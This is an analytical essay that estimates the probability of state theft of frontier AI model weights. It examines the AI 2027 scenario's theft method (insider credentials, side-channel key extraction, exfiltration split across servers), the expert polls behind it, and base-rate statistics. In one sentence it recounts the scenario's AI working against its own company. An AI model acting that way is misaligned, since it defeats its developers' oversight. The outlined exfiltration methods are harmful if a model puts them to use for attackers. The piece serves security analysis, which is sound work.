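The same difficulty may have kept weight theft out of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, which had 61 traders in March 2026. They were betting on the leading AI company's revenue, the mood of the public debate, the skills of AI programmers, the size of the largest public model, and whether China would nationalize its AI research, which stood at 9%. The scenario's theft comes too late for a market that ends in 2026, but the market's creator had also promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI secretly has a model that speeds up its own research. Whether someone has secretly stolen weights is a question of this kind.

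Expert panels could ask about hidden thefts, because experts can state their beliefs even if nobody will ever check them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which AI experts, forecasters with strong records, and members of the public gave probabilities for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, democratic decline in the largest economies, and government restrictions on releasing a model. The survey did not cover weight theft. The closest thing to an expert panel on that topic is the anonymous polling of security professionals that partly informed AI 2027's *Security Forecast*.

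## The AI 2027 scenario and the poll of security professionals behind it

The anonymous polls took place at two AI security events, in November 2024 and January 2025. Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, used the answers in a security forecast that came out with AI 2027 in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published the scenario. Dean worked on it part-time with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had done scenario planning at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the story to make it more engaging.

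AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI far surpasses the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027, and in one of the story's two endings it kills almost everyone in 2030. The theft keeps the race close. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that it lets China keep "near-parity". Later, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. The main argument against slowing is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

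### The theft in the story

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader commits to an all-out AI effort, and its intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

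Waiting is the better choice if the model gains value faster than the chance of success falls. If Agent-2 is worth twice as much to China as Agent-1, China should wait unless it expects its chance of success to fall by more than half. In the scenario, China waits. Agent-1 eventually doubles the pace of OpenBrain's research on better algorithms, and Agent-2 triples it. In February 2027 OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the American government, which demands tighter security, and China steals the model before the changes take effect.

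The thieves have the credentials of an insider with administrator rights, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. They use a side channel, a way of working out a secret from how a chip behaves, to extract the keys that protect the weights. About 25 servers each send about 4% of a 3-terabyte file, at up to 1 gigabyte per second. The data center can send about 100 gigabytes per second, so no single transfer stands out. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's traffic notices something odd, and the company's leaders tell the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model, but starts too late and fails.

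### What a weights security level measures

The security forecast for AI 2027 adapts RAND's scale of attackers and defenses, adding a deadline and exact odds. A company is at weights security level 3 (WSL3) if it has a 95% chance of stopping an OC3 attacker who tries to steal its frontier weights in under two months. The other levels apply the same test to other classes of attacker.

In the forecast, the frontier model of April 2027 is a 10-terabyte file. Stealing it within two months would mean transferring 5 terabytes a month, or about 2 megabytes per second, which is roughly what one high-quality video stream uses.

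The 95% applies to a single attempt. If an attacker tried every two months and each attempt were independent, a company at the matching level would have a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year (1 − 0.95⁶) and a 46% chance within two. Real attempts would not be independent, because both sides learn from a failure. Still, a state that keeps trying could have a fair chance of stealing the weights even from a company with the top rating.

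The table gives Dean's projections. Its last two rows count people with access to OpenBrain's most valuable research secrets, a wider group than those who could copy the weights.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's weights security level | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent's weights security level | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
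| Size of the frontier model's file | 1 to 2 TB | 4 TB | 8 TB | 10 TB | 8 TB | 5 TB |
| OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 because about 1,000 employees at the leading company worked with weights every day, which made theft by insiders hard to stop. Google might already have been at level 3. Dean expected little improvement in 2025, since strong open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek made American weights less worth guarding. He expected that in 2026 models would start to speed up AI research, the lead over China would matter more, and companies would spend enough to reach level 3. He forecast that the American government would step in after the theft, and that getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year.

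Dean's 3.3 for December 2026 looks about right, or slightly generous. The reviews that the Financial Times described that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, although they used RAND's scale. In July 2026, Hacktron, a security startup with far fewer resources than an intelligence agency, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts (Harjas 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*).

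### Why level 3 leaves the door open

Level 3 covers criminals and insiders, while a standard state operation is one class higher, at OC4. A company below level 4 has less than a 95% chance of stopping such an operation within two months, so its chance could be 90% or 10%. The decimals in the table presumably mark progress toward the next level, but Dean gave no rule for converting them into odds.

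Level 3 therefore makes state theft possible but not necessarily likely. Forecasting theft in a given period also requires estimating the chance that China tries and the chance that it succeeds, and Dean did not estimate either.

The forecast and the story are also hard to reconcile on one important point. Dean wrote that the main challenge in reaching level 3 is restricting the fast internet connections out of data centers, and OpenBrain reaches that level by the end of 2026. Two months later, the thieves send out the whole model over fast connections, many of which OpenBrain closes only after the theft, on its way to level 4. If OpenBrain had restricted them when the forecast suggests, the two-hour theft could not have happened as described, though a slower one might have. The file is also smaller in the story, at 3 terabytes instead of the forecast's 8 or 10, but this hardly matters because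 10 terabytes would take about seven minutes to send at the story's speeds.

### The two polls

The first poll took place on November 16, 2024, at an AI security workshop at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. Of the 30 people in the session, 27 responded to the statement that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from an American company before 2030. Twenty-one agreed (78%), four were neutral and two disagreed.

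Seventeen of the same group agreed that no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a government effort with a budget above $100 billion could protect a whole AI project to that level in under six months, and six thought it could.

The second poll took place over Zoom on January 23, 2025, with ten participants, who this time answered with numbers. They gave a 46.9% chance, presumably an average, that the American government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Dean reports a response rate of 90%, so the figure may come from only nine people.

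Dean raised the 46.9% slightly, reasoning that the US government would watch AI companies more closely if AI progressed as fast as in the scenario. In the story, the government therefore finds out within four weeks. The participants also gave a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate data center, or one of similar size, would meet level 5 standards before 2028. Dean raised that estimate too, and in the story the leading American project reaches level 5 around the end of 2027.

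The choice is defensible, because a story has to pick one outcome and the odds of Washington finding out were close to even. Both adjustments also favored the American side, so they did not exaggerate the threat from China. But much of the later plot depends on this choice. China gets only one chance because its theft will be discovered. If the participants were right that Washington would more often than not still be unaware a month later, China might have taken Agent-1 as well and come back for later models. OpenBrain could still notice a theft the government missed, but it would then be up to the company to act.

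If a theft happened in February 2027, as in the scenario, the participants' 46.9% figure implies a better than even chance that the US government would not know by the end of March. The public would usually learn even later, so the theft might not be in the news in early 2027.

### From the polls to February 2027

The January question assumed that a theft had happened, and respondents in November said only whether they agreed, so neither poll produced an estimate of the probability of a theft by a given date.

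The share of participants who agreed is not the probability they assigned to theft. If all 27 had put the chance of theft at 55%, agreement could have been 100%. Suppose agreeing meant a probability between 50% and 100%, being neutral meant 50%, and disagreeing meant 0% to 50%. The group's average estimate could then have been anywhere from 46% to 89%. Some participants may also have read "most likely" as much stronger than "more likely than not", which would push the average up.

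The poll's deadline is also much later than the theft in the scenario. The poll covered about 61 months, and the theft comes 27 months in. If *P* is the chance of a theft in the whole period of length *T*, and the risk is the same in every month, the chance of a theft within the first *t* months is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*). Treating the 78% as a probability, which it isn't, gives about 49% by the end of February 2027 and only 2.4% for any single month. If *P* is 50%, the figures are about 27% and 1.1%.

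In AI 2027, however, the risk isn't the same in every month. China's motive becomes urgent when models start to speed up AI research, and its opportunity ends when the American government raises security to level 5. Most of the risk therefore falls in a short period, around 2027 in the scenario. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how fast AI improves, which the November poll did not ask about. A participant who expected AI of that kind in 2029 could have agreed with the poll's statement and still thought a theft by February 2027 unlikely.

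The November question was broader than the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals from the leading company. It counted theft by any state, including Russia or North Korea, from any American company with a frontier model.

The 27 people were also not a random sample of security professionals. They had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security in Berkeley, and people who worry about stolen weights are more likely to do that. They may know more than most of their colleagues about how AI companies protect their models, so the way they were selected doesn't make them wrong. Even if the sample had been random, the true share who agree would probably lie between 59% and 89%.

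Later opinion is similar but includes no numerical estimate. At a January 2026 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) heard significant concern that many AI companies had security closer to that of a university or startup, and that intruders could get in without anyone noticing. Participants treated weight theft as a geopolitical risk. Such workshops draw on overlapping groups of people, so agreement between several of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

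The 78% agreement in the November poll is compatible with low odds on the prediction markets, because the markets depended on someone announcing the theft and the poll did not. Within its limits, the poll is good evidence that a group of people who follow AI security thought a state would probably succeed within about five years, but it does not support a forecast of a particular month.

### Spies on the staff

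The forecast also depends on an estimate of how many employees are working for China. Dean assumed that 0.5% of the staff with access to key secrets were spies, rising to 1% in 2026. Dean described the starting figure as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, which would mean about five spies.

The comparison depends heavily on who counts as important. Two of the four known Los Alamos spies were a machinist and a technician, who may not have ranked among the top 1,000 people. The whole project employed more than 100,000 people, and five spies among 100,000 would be 0.005%. Spying on the Manhattan Project is also one of the most famous cases of successful espionage, so a typical secret project may have had fewer spies. The true number of Manhattan Project spies could also be higher, because historians confirmed one of the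 four only in 2019 and may have missed others.

The January poll offers a rough check on Dean's starting figure. Participants gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen them to avoid this, and a 31.7% chance for a Chinese project. If each person has the same independent chance of being compromised, 51% implies about 0.36% per person, close to Dean's figure. The participants probably knew the same wartime history, though, so the poll isn't independent support.

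The conclusion that China would have a spy inside the company holds even if the estimated rate of spies is wrong by a fairly large margin. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one is over 99%. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance is still about 39%, or about 63% with 2,000 people. The theft in the scenario also requires the credentials of someone with administrator rights to the servers that hold the weights, and a researcher who knows the company's secrets may not have those rights.

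Algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal than weights. Dean compared 1 kilobyte of key findings a month with 2 terabytes of weights, and noted that employees can probably reproduce secrets from memory. The weights are about two billion times larger than the findings, though Dean put the ratio at a million. In AI 2027, China has been taking algorithmic secrets and sometimes code for years before it takes the weights.

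### What the authors have said about it since

AI 2027 includes the theft mainly because its authors think companies' defenses will be too weak. AI Futures Project's *About Us* said that security at any leading AI company was unlikely to become good enough to stop China in the near future. The same page describes a role-playing exercise that the authors have run more than 30 times with researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, after China has stolen the weights of an AI that outperforms human programmers, so although these sessions informed the scenario, they can't support its assumption that the theft happens.

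AI 2027 states that its forecast for 2025 and 2026 has much firmer grounds than what follows, and it places the theft in February 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland said he and his co-authors had tried to give the most likely outcome on main points such as the timing of advanced AI and the role of government, but expected most of the specific details to be wrong. They also avoided choosing the most likely outcome month by month. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance each month, the most likely outcome in every month is that nothing happens, and the story ends up too calm. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, a 3% monthly chance gives about a 63% chance that the event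 happens at least once. Lifland used the 3% as an illustration, not as an estimate for theft, but the same reasoning lets a writer include a theft that is probable over several years, though improbable in any given month. February 2027 is then one of many possible dates.

The implied date of the theft has also moved with the rest of the schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected speed. It gave no new date for the theft. If the theft kept its place in the sequence, the 22 months from publication to theft would stretch to about 34, which puts it in early 2028. The paper also forecast slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the theft further. But in April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their estimates for fully automated programming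 about a year and a half earlier, according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had supplied estimates for the scenario. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029, so the revision puts it around the middle of 2028.

Leading American companies were also closer together than AI 2027 had forecast, with a gap of up to two months instead of three to nine. This makes theft easier than in the scenario, where China has to beat the security of one company that is far ahead. If several companies have nearly equal models, a thief can target the one with the weakest security and still get a model almost as good as the best.

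FutureSearch noted that China had been "noticeably absent" over the scenario's first year, or that its activity was not publicly known, and treated this as evidence against a major Chinese role. This is fair evidence about China's public commitment to the AI race but weak evidence about theft, because the scenario's thieves work in secret and steal nothing as large as the weights before 2027.

China's motives are a better reason for doubt. In testimony to a US government commission on China, Lohn (2026) accepted that China might want to steal weights, algorithms or chips to strengthen its own industry and weaken American companies. But Lohn argued that China appears to be in a different race from American companies, which are trying to build the most capable AI at any cost. In the scenario, China's leader joins the American race in mid-2026. If that doesn't happen, China still has reasons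 to steal a model, but fewer reasons to risk its best access to do so by a particular month.

Some critics thought the scenario had too few thefts. One reader found it naive to assume that China could take the weights only once or twice. One of the authors replied that whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 had been a toss-up. The team had settled on a single theft because the company and the government could quickly make another theft slower and harder, and because China, two or three months behind, had less to gain from it. A researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release came to think China would probably have stolen the full weights again, having lost confidence in limits on how much data can leave a data center because models were getting smaller and compression was improving. Mistral's leaked model supports the point about compression, since it rivaled much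 stronger models when compressed to less than a third of its full size.

Other well-known scenarios are less specific. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo to OpenAI's board had warned about Chinese espionage, published the essay series Situational Awareness in 2024. One of its essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, considers human-level AI in 2027 and describes companies that could barely keep out amateurs, let alone the Chinese Ministry of State Security. Aschenbrenner conceded that losing the weights of GPT-4 would matter little and worried more about the secrets behind later models, which companies were already developing. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found that the series' clearest mistake was expecting open models to fade. If open models stay close to the best closed ones, a stolen model gives a state less of an advantage. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, published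 in July 2026, doesn't update the odds of theft, because, as a critique titled *AI 2040* points out, it describes what people should do about advanced AI and not what the project expects.

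## What the record implies as a yearly probability

Neither the poll of security professionals nor AI 2027 gives a yearly probability of theft, but the public record can be used to estimate one, given a few assumptions. Nobody has publicly confirmed a state theft of a frontier model's weights since at least January 2023. From that, a standard formula for rare events gives an 11% to 20% chance that a state theft will happen in the next year and become public. If only three thefts in ten would have come to light by now, the chance of any state theft in the next year, hidden or not, is 26% to 46%. These ranges are wide because the record is short, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions.

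### Turning a count into a probability

Suppose thefts happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per year. The chance of no theft in *T* years is then e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.2 thefts a year, for example, the chance of five years without one is e^(−1), or about 37%.

Nobody knows λ, so the calculation considers every possible rate. Each rate starts with a weight for how plausible it seems before anyone looks at the record. The next step multiplies each weight by the chance that this rate would have produced the record we have. High rates lose most of their weight, because they make nearly four years without a theft unlikely. The last step averages the chance of a theft in the next *t* years over all the rates, using the new weights. The result is simple:

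P(at least one in the next *t* years) = 1 − (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^*a*

Here *T* is the number of years observed and *t* is the number of years ahead. The exponent *a* is the number of events seen in those years, plus an amount that depends on the starting weights.

The amount is 1 if every rate starts with the same weight, and 0.5 if the weights are proportional to 1/√λ, which favors low rates. The 0.5 comes from a rule that the statistician Harold Jeffreys published in 1946. The rule is attractive because it gives the same answer whether one describes the process by its rate or by the average gap between events.

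The 1 goes back to the French mathematician Laplace. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, Laplace put the chance that it will happen next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten quiet years, this formula gives an 11/12 chance of another quiet year. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes Laplace's account as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after that of Bayes.

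When there is no natural unit to count, the answer from Laplace's rule depends on the unit chosen. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Counting that as one quiet decade gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too, but counting it as ten quiet years gives 52%. They fixed this by treating time as continuous. They first tried weights proportional to 1/λ, which add nothing to the count, but with no events on record these gave the event a probability of zero. They then added one imaginary event, a "virtual success", which gives the formula above with *a* equal to the count plus 1.

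### State thefts and leaks since January 2023

January 2023, just before LLaMA and GPT-4 came out, is a reasonable starting point. From then to December 6, 2026 is 3.93 years (*T*), and from that date to the start of 2030 is another 3.07 (*t*), so *T*/(*T* + *t*) is 3.93/7, or 0.561. With no known state theft, *a* is 0.5 or 1. The chance of a theft before 2030 is about 25% (1 − √0.561) if *a* is 0.5, and about 44% (1 − 0.561) if *a* is 1.

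With two leaks, LLaMA and Mistral's miqu, *a* is 2.5 or 3. The lower figure in each range in the table comes from adding 0.5 to the count of leaks, and the higher figure comes from adding 1.

| Event | Seen since January 2023 | By the end of February 2027 | In the next year | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known state theft | 0 | 3% to 6% | 11% to 20% | 25% to 44% |
| Public leak of a strong model | 2 | 13% to 16% | 43% to 49% | 76% to 82% |

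The count of zero state thefts excludes distillation by definition. Including it, and counting each of the six Chinese companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused as one state theft, would give a probability of about 98% before 2030. One confirmed theft of weights would raise the 25% estimate to 58% and the 44% estimate to 68%.

The leak figures also need a correction. If the observation period starts with the first event, Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving that event out of the count, because its inclusion was guaranteed. The period used here nearly does this, since it starts in January 2023, only two months before the LLaMA leak. Starting on the day of that leak and not counting it lowers the chance of another leak before 2030 to between 59% and 70%. Counting only LLaMA, since miqu was not a frontier model, has a similar effect.

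The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful for leaks. Both leaks came in the first 13 months, and no comparable leak has followed, apart from the copy of Llama 3.1 that got out just before Meta published it. Two leaks placed at random in the 3.93 years would both fall in the first 13 months only about 7% of the time. The rate was probably higher in 2023 than it is now, so 76% to 82% is probably too high.

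The estimate for state theft also depends on the start date. OpenAI was already keeping GPT-3's weights private in 2020, so a spy could have wanted them then. But models from before late 2024 may not have been worth a major operation. The distillation campaigns were under way by that time, which suggests that Chinese companies then wanted the capabilities of American models.

| Observation starts | *T* | State theft by the end of February 2027 | State theft before 2030 |
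|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 6.93 | 2% to 3% | 17% to 31% |
| January 2023 | 3.93 | 3% to 6% | 25% to 44% |
| January 2025 | 1.93 | 6% to 11% | 38% to 61% |

Starting the count later gives a higher probability because it leaves out years in which nothing happened. Leaving them out is justified only if states had little interest in the weights during those years.

These choices would matter less with a longer record. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between 2022 and 2030. Based on the last three such earthquakes, their weights gave 62% and Laplace's rule gave 76%, a gap of 14 points. With the last 14 earthquakes, the gap was about five points. For state theft, which has no events on record, the gap between the two starting assumptions is 19 points.

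### Allowing for hidden thefts

The calculation so far assumes that every theft becomes publicly known. If only a share *q* of state thefts since 2023 would be known by now, known thefts happen at a rate of *q*λ. The 3.93 years without a known theft then provide only as much evidence as 3.93 × *q* years in which every theft was visible, so *qT* replaces *T* in the calculation. With *q* = 0.3, *qT* is 1.18 years, and the chance of a state theft before 2030 rises to between 47% and 72%.

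The same reasoning gives the chance that a state has already stolen weights without anyone saying so, which is 1 − *q*^*a*.

| Share known by now (*q*) | By the end of February 2027 | In the next year | Before 2030 | Already happened, but hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% to 6% | 11% to 20% | 25% to 44% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% to 11% | 19% to 34% | 38% to 61% | 29% to 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% to 16% | 26% to 46% | 47% to 72% | 45% to 70% |
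| 0.1 | 21% to 37% | 47% to 72% | 66% to 89% | 68% to 90% |

The value of *q* is a guess, because nobody has the data to measure it. If half of all thefts eventually became public, after an average delay of 18 months, about 32% of thefts over the whole period would be known by now, which would put *q* near 0.3. That delay is in the range of those in the OpenAI forum and Google cases. The share is below half because some recent thefts that will eventually become public probably would not have done so yet. RAND's experts, who thought the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks never become public, would presumably choose 0.1 or less. The size of weight files is a reason to choose a higher value, since it should make their theft easier to notice than the theft of documents.

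The top row also gives the chance of a known theft, roughly 25% to 44% before 2030. This holds whatever *q* is, provided the share of thefts that come to light stays the same, because known thefts then have a steady rate of their own and the record contains none. The top row is therefore the right comparison for a forecasting question that depends on an announcement. The rows below it are the right comparison for a scenario in which a state takes the file, whether or not the theft becomes known.

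### Why the highest figures are too high

The 0.1 row should not be taken literally. As *q* shrinks, the formula's probability of theft approaches 1, even though a smaller *q* means only that we know less. This happens because both starting assumptions give a lot of weight to very high rates, such as ten thefts a year, and only years of observation can remove that weight. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast. At *q* = 0.1, the record counts as less than five months of observation, and the forecast covers three years.

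The formula's result also doesn't depend on which event is being forecast. With no events on record and *a* = 1, it always gives a 50% chance that the event will happen within another period as long as the one observed. It would give the same 44% chance before 2030 for a theft of weights by Iceland. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first period, before there is any evidence. It recommends choosing a lower starting chance based on comparable cases or common sense.

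For thefts this is easy to do. Let *p* be the chance of a state theft in a single year, as someone might have judged it before 2023. If the count still gets a 1 added to it, the chance of a theft in the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T*₀ + *qT* + *t*), where *T*₀ = 1/*p* − 1

*T*₀ works like extra years without a theft before the record begins. A starting chance of 10% is worth nine such years, and 20% is worth four. With *q* = 0.3, the results are:

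| Starting chance per year | By the end of February 2027 | In the next year | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 4% | 16% | 37% |

Hidden thefts now matter much less. Even if no theft could ever become public, making the record uninformative, the chance of a theft before 2030 would be the 25% or 43% implied by the starting chances. These figures are more believable than the 72% and 89% above because they do not depend on treating ten thefts a year as plausible.

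Any yearly probability of state theft depends on judgment. The espionage cases show that strong states can steal well-guarded technology, but they don't provide the denominator needed to calculate a yearly chance. A starting figure of 20% is defensible because several governments have reason to want the weights, and 10% is defensible because such operations are expensive and compete with other priorities. A figure of 1% would be hard to reconcile with the companies' weak defenses.

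### What the forecasts imply per year

To compare forecasts that cover different periods, we can convert each one into a yearly rate. If the rate is *r*, the chance of no event in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Setting this equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the forecast probability, gives

*r* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 41% on Manifold's four-company market on May 9, 2026 covered the 0.65 years left until the deadline. Since −ln(0.59) is 0.53, the implied rate is about 0.82 disclosed thefts a year.

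| Forecast | Event | Probability | Years covered | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold price, May 2026 | One of four companies discloses a theft by hackers | 41% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Automated trader on that market | The same | 18% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Metaculus page, December 2024 | Any theft or leak from a leading company | 65%, if it is a real forecast | 5.05 | 0.21 |
| Security workshop, November 2024 | Any state theft from an American company | 46% to 89% | 5.13 | 0.12 to 0.43 |

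The market's rate of 0.82 disclosed thefts a year is hard to reconcile with the record. If that rate had applied since January 2023, the chance of seeing none by now would be about 4%. Traders may have thought the danger was rising, but they would have had to expect a steep rise. In May, the market was about two and a half years old and there had been no qualifying announcement. For a period of that length, the formula gives an 11% to 21% chance of one in the rest of 2026. The trader's 18% is inside that range, while the market price is about twice the top of it.

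The 65% from Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* is even less reliable, because it may be a value from a form field rather than a crowd forecast. If it was the view of the six forecasters, they expected about 0.21 thefts or leaks a year, well under half the 0.51 a year that the two known leaks imply. That would be sensible if they thought the leaks of 2023 and 2024 belonged to a period when companies handed out weights freely. The 0.21 rate is also lower than the rate the four-company market implies for a much narrower event, so either at least one of the two figures is badly wrong or opinion changed a lot between 2024 and 2026.

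The workshop's range comes from the possible averages worked out earlier for its 78% agreement. Its row is the most useful for state theft because the statement covered hidden thefts as well as public ones. At those rates, the chance of a state theft between now and 2030 is 31% to 73%, close to the range the formula gives with *q* = 0.3. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since both ranges are wide enough to overlap with most reasonable opinions.

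Other crowd figures should not be converted to yearly rates. The 50% on Manifold's Russia market would give 0.17 attributed thefts a year, but if 50% is only the default opening price, it isn't a forecast. Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that the models in the Hugging Face break-in had taken OpenAI weights, but that question is about a single event in July 2026, so it has no yearly rate.

The old Metaculus forecast for OPT-175B gave a 1% chance of a leak in the last eight months of 2022, which converts to 0.015 a year, or one leak in about 66 years. But that forecast covered only one model, and the rate for all the models at all the leading companies should be many times higher. Comparing 0.015 with the market's 0.82 would mostly be comparing one model with several companies' models.

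### How the scenario compares

AI 2027 gives a date for China's theft but no probability, and its security forecast describes many of its own predictions as highly uncertain. The fair comparison is therefore with the chance of a theft by that date, estimated from the record. The period from December 6, 2026 to the end of February 2027 is 85 days, or 0.23 years. For that period, the formula gives 3% to 6% if every theft would be known, and 9% to 16% with *q* = 0.3. The more cautious starting chances give 2% to 4%, and the workshop's rates give 3% to 10%. For February alone, the formula gives 1% to 5%, depending on *q* and the starting assumption.

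All these figures cover theft by any state from any company with a frontier model. The scenario requires China to take the leading company's best model, which is less likely. If China accounted for half of the risk and the leading company for half of China's targets, the figures would fall to a quarter of their values. These shares are only illustrative, but no plausible split would put the chance of this theft by the end of February much above 5%.

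The date looked more plausible when the scenario came out in April 2025. Applied to the record at that time, the same formula would have given a 26% to 46% chance of a publicly known state theft by the end of February 2027, and a 49% to 74% chance of any state theft with *q* = 0.3. Including a theft somewhere in those 23 months was a reasonable choice for a story. The probability has dropped since then mostly because about 20 of the 23 months have passed, and a theft in those months, even a hidden one, would not be the theft in the story.

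The scenario's date for the theft also depends on its fast timeline, which a steady rate doesn't account for. In the story, China steals the model when AI is already tripling the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a state theft by the end of February is 50% if AI progress is that fast and 4% otherwise. Someone who gives the fast timeline a 10% chance should put the chance of theft at about 9%, and someone who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 27%. Much of the disagreement about the theft would then come from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, which a count of past thefts can't settle.

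If the theft keeps its place in the sequence but the whole schedule slips to early 2028, as the authors' grading of their 2025 predictions would suggest, the record gives it a higher probability. By the end of March 2028, the formula gives 13% to 25% for a known state theft and, with *q* = 0.3, 31% to 53% for any state theft.

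## Whether the past rate holds for the next few years

The yearly probabilities above depend on states stealing weights about as often until 2030 as they have since 2023. Several things that affect this rate changed in 2026. The most capable models became more valuable, AI began to do much of the work in hacking operations, and companies ran their models in more places. Companies also added defenses, and the American government took more interest in foreign copying of AI. Chinese companies copied the abilities of American models on a very large scale without obtaining the weights. This copying could be a step toward theft or a reason not to attempt it.

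### Models that companies keep to themselves

Stealing weights makes most sense when there is no other way to use the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model. Its staff use it "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Companies have always had new models to themselves for a few months, but a rival gains nothing by waiting for a model that never comes out.

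Model 2 is also close to the kind of model Banerjee thought most worth stealing, an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which the general public can't use either. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, about a month's progress, though thezvi suspected that the index understates the lead.

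Governments have their own reasons to want such models. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects finance and secret communications, according to Faisal. A spy agency that obtained these discoveries could in theory read large amounts of stored foreign data.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen was writing about threats to China and did not accuse anyone of using the models against it. His statement is weak evidence of a plan to steal the models, but it leaves little doubt that the head of the agency best placed to try understands their value.

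However, a more valuable model's weights will not necessarily be stolen. A spy inside the company could take a short document describing an encryption flaw the model found, instead of the multi-terabyte weight file. A model that only employees use also probably exists in fewer copies than one that customers use worldwide.

### AI in the hands of attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviews hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI had closed much of the gap in labor and tools between state operations and lone hackers. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

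The spy was part of a group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian state hackers behind SolarWinds. The group used AI for much of its work, including writing its tools, running its phishing and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In 2026 it stole one target's protected technology, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

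Criminals have become faster. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. RAND had hoped that the size of weight files would help defenders notice a theft, but a terabyte is already within the size range of a compressed frontier model.

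Cheaper labor weakens one of the better reasons for choosing a low starting probability. Jeffrey argued that states can compromise almost any target but must choose among them because operations are expensive. RAND's OC4 class assumes a team of 100 and a budget of $10 million. If AI does most of the team's work, a state can attempt more such operations, and smaller states can attempt their first. Anthropic added that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Public attribution would then become rarer, and a larger share of thefts would be missing from the public record.

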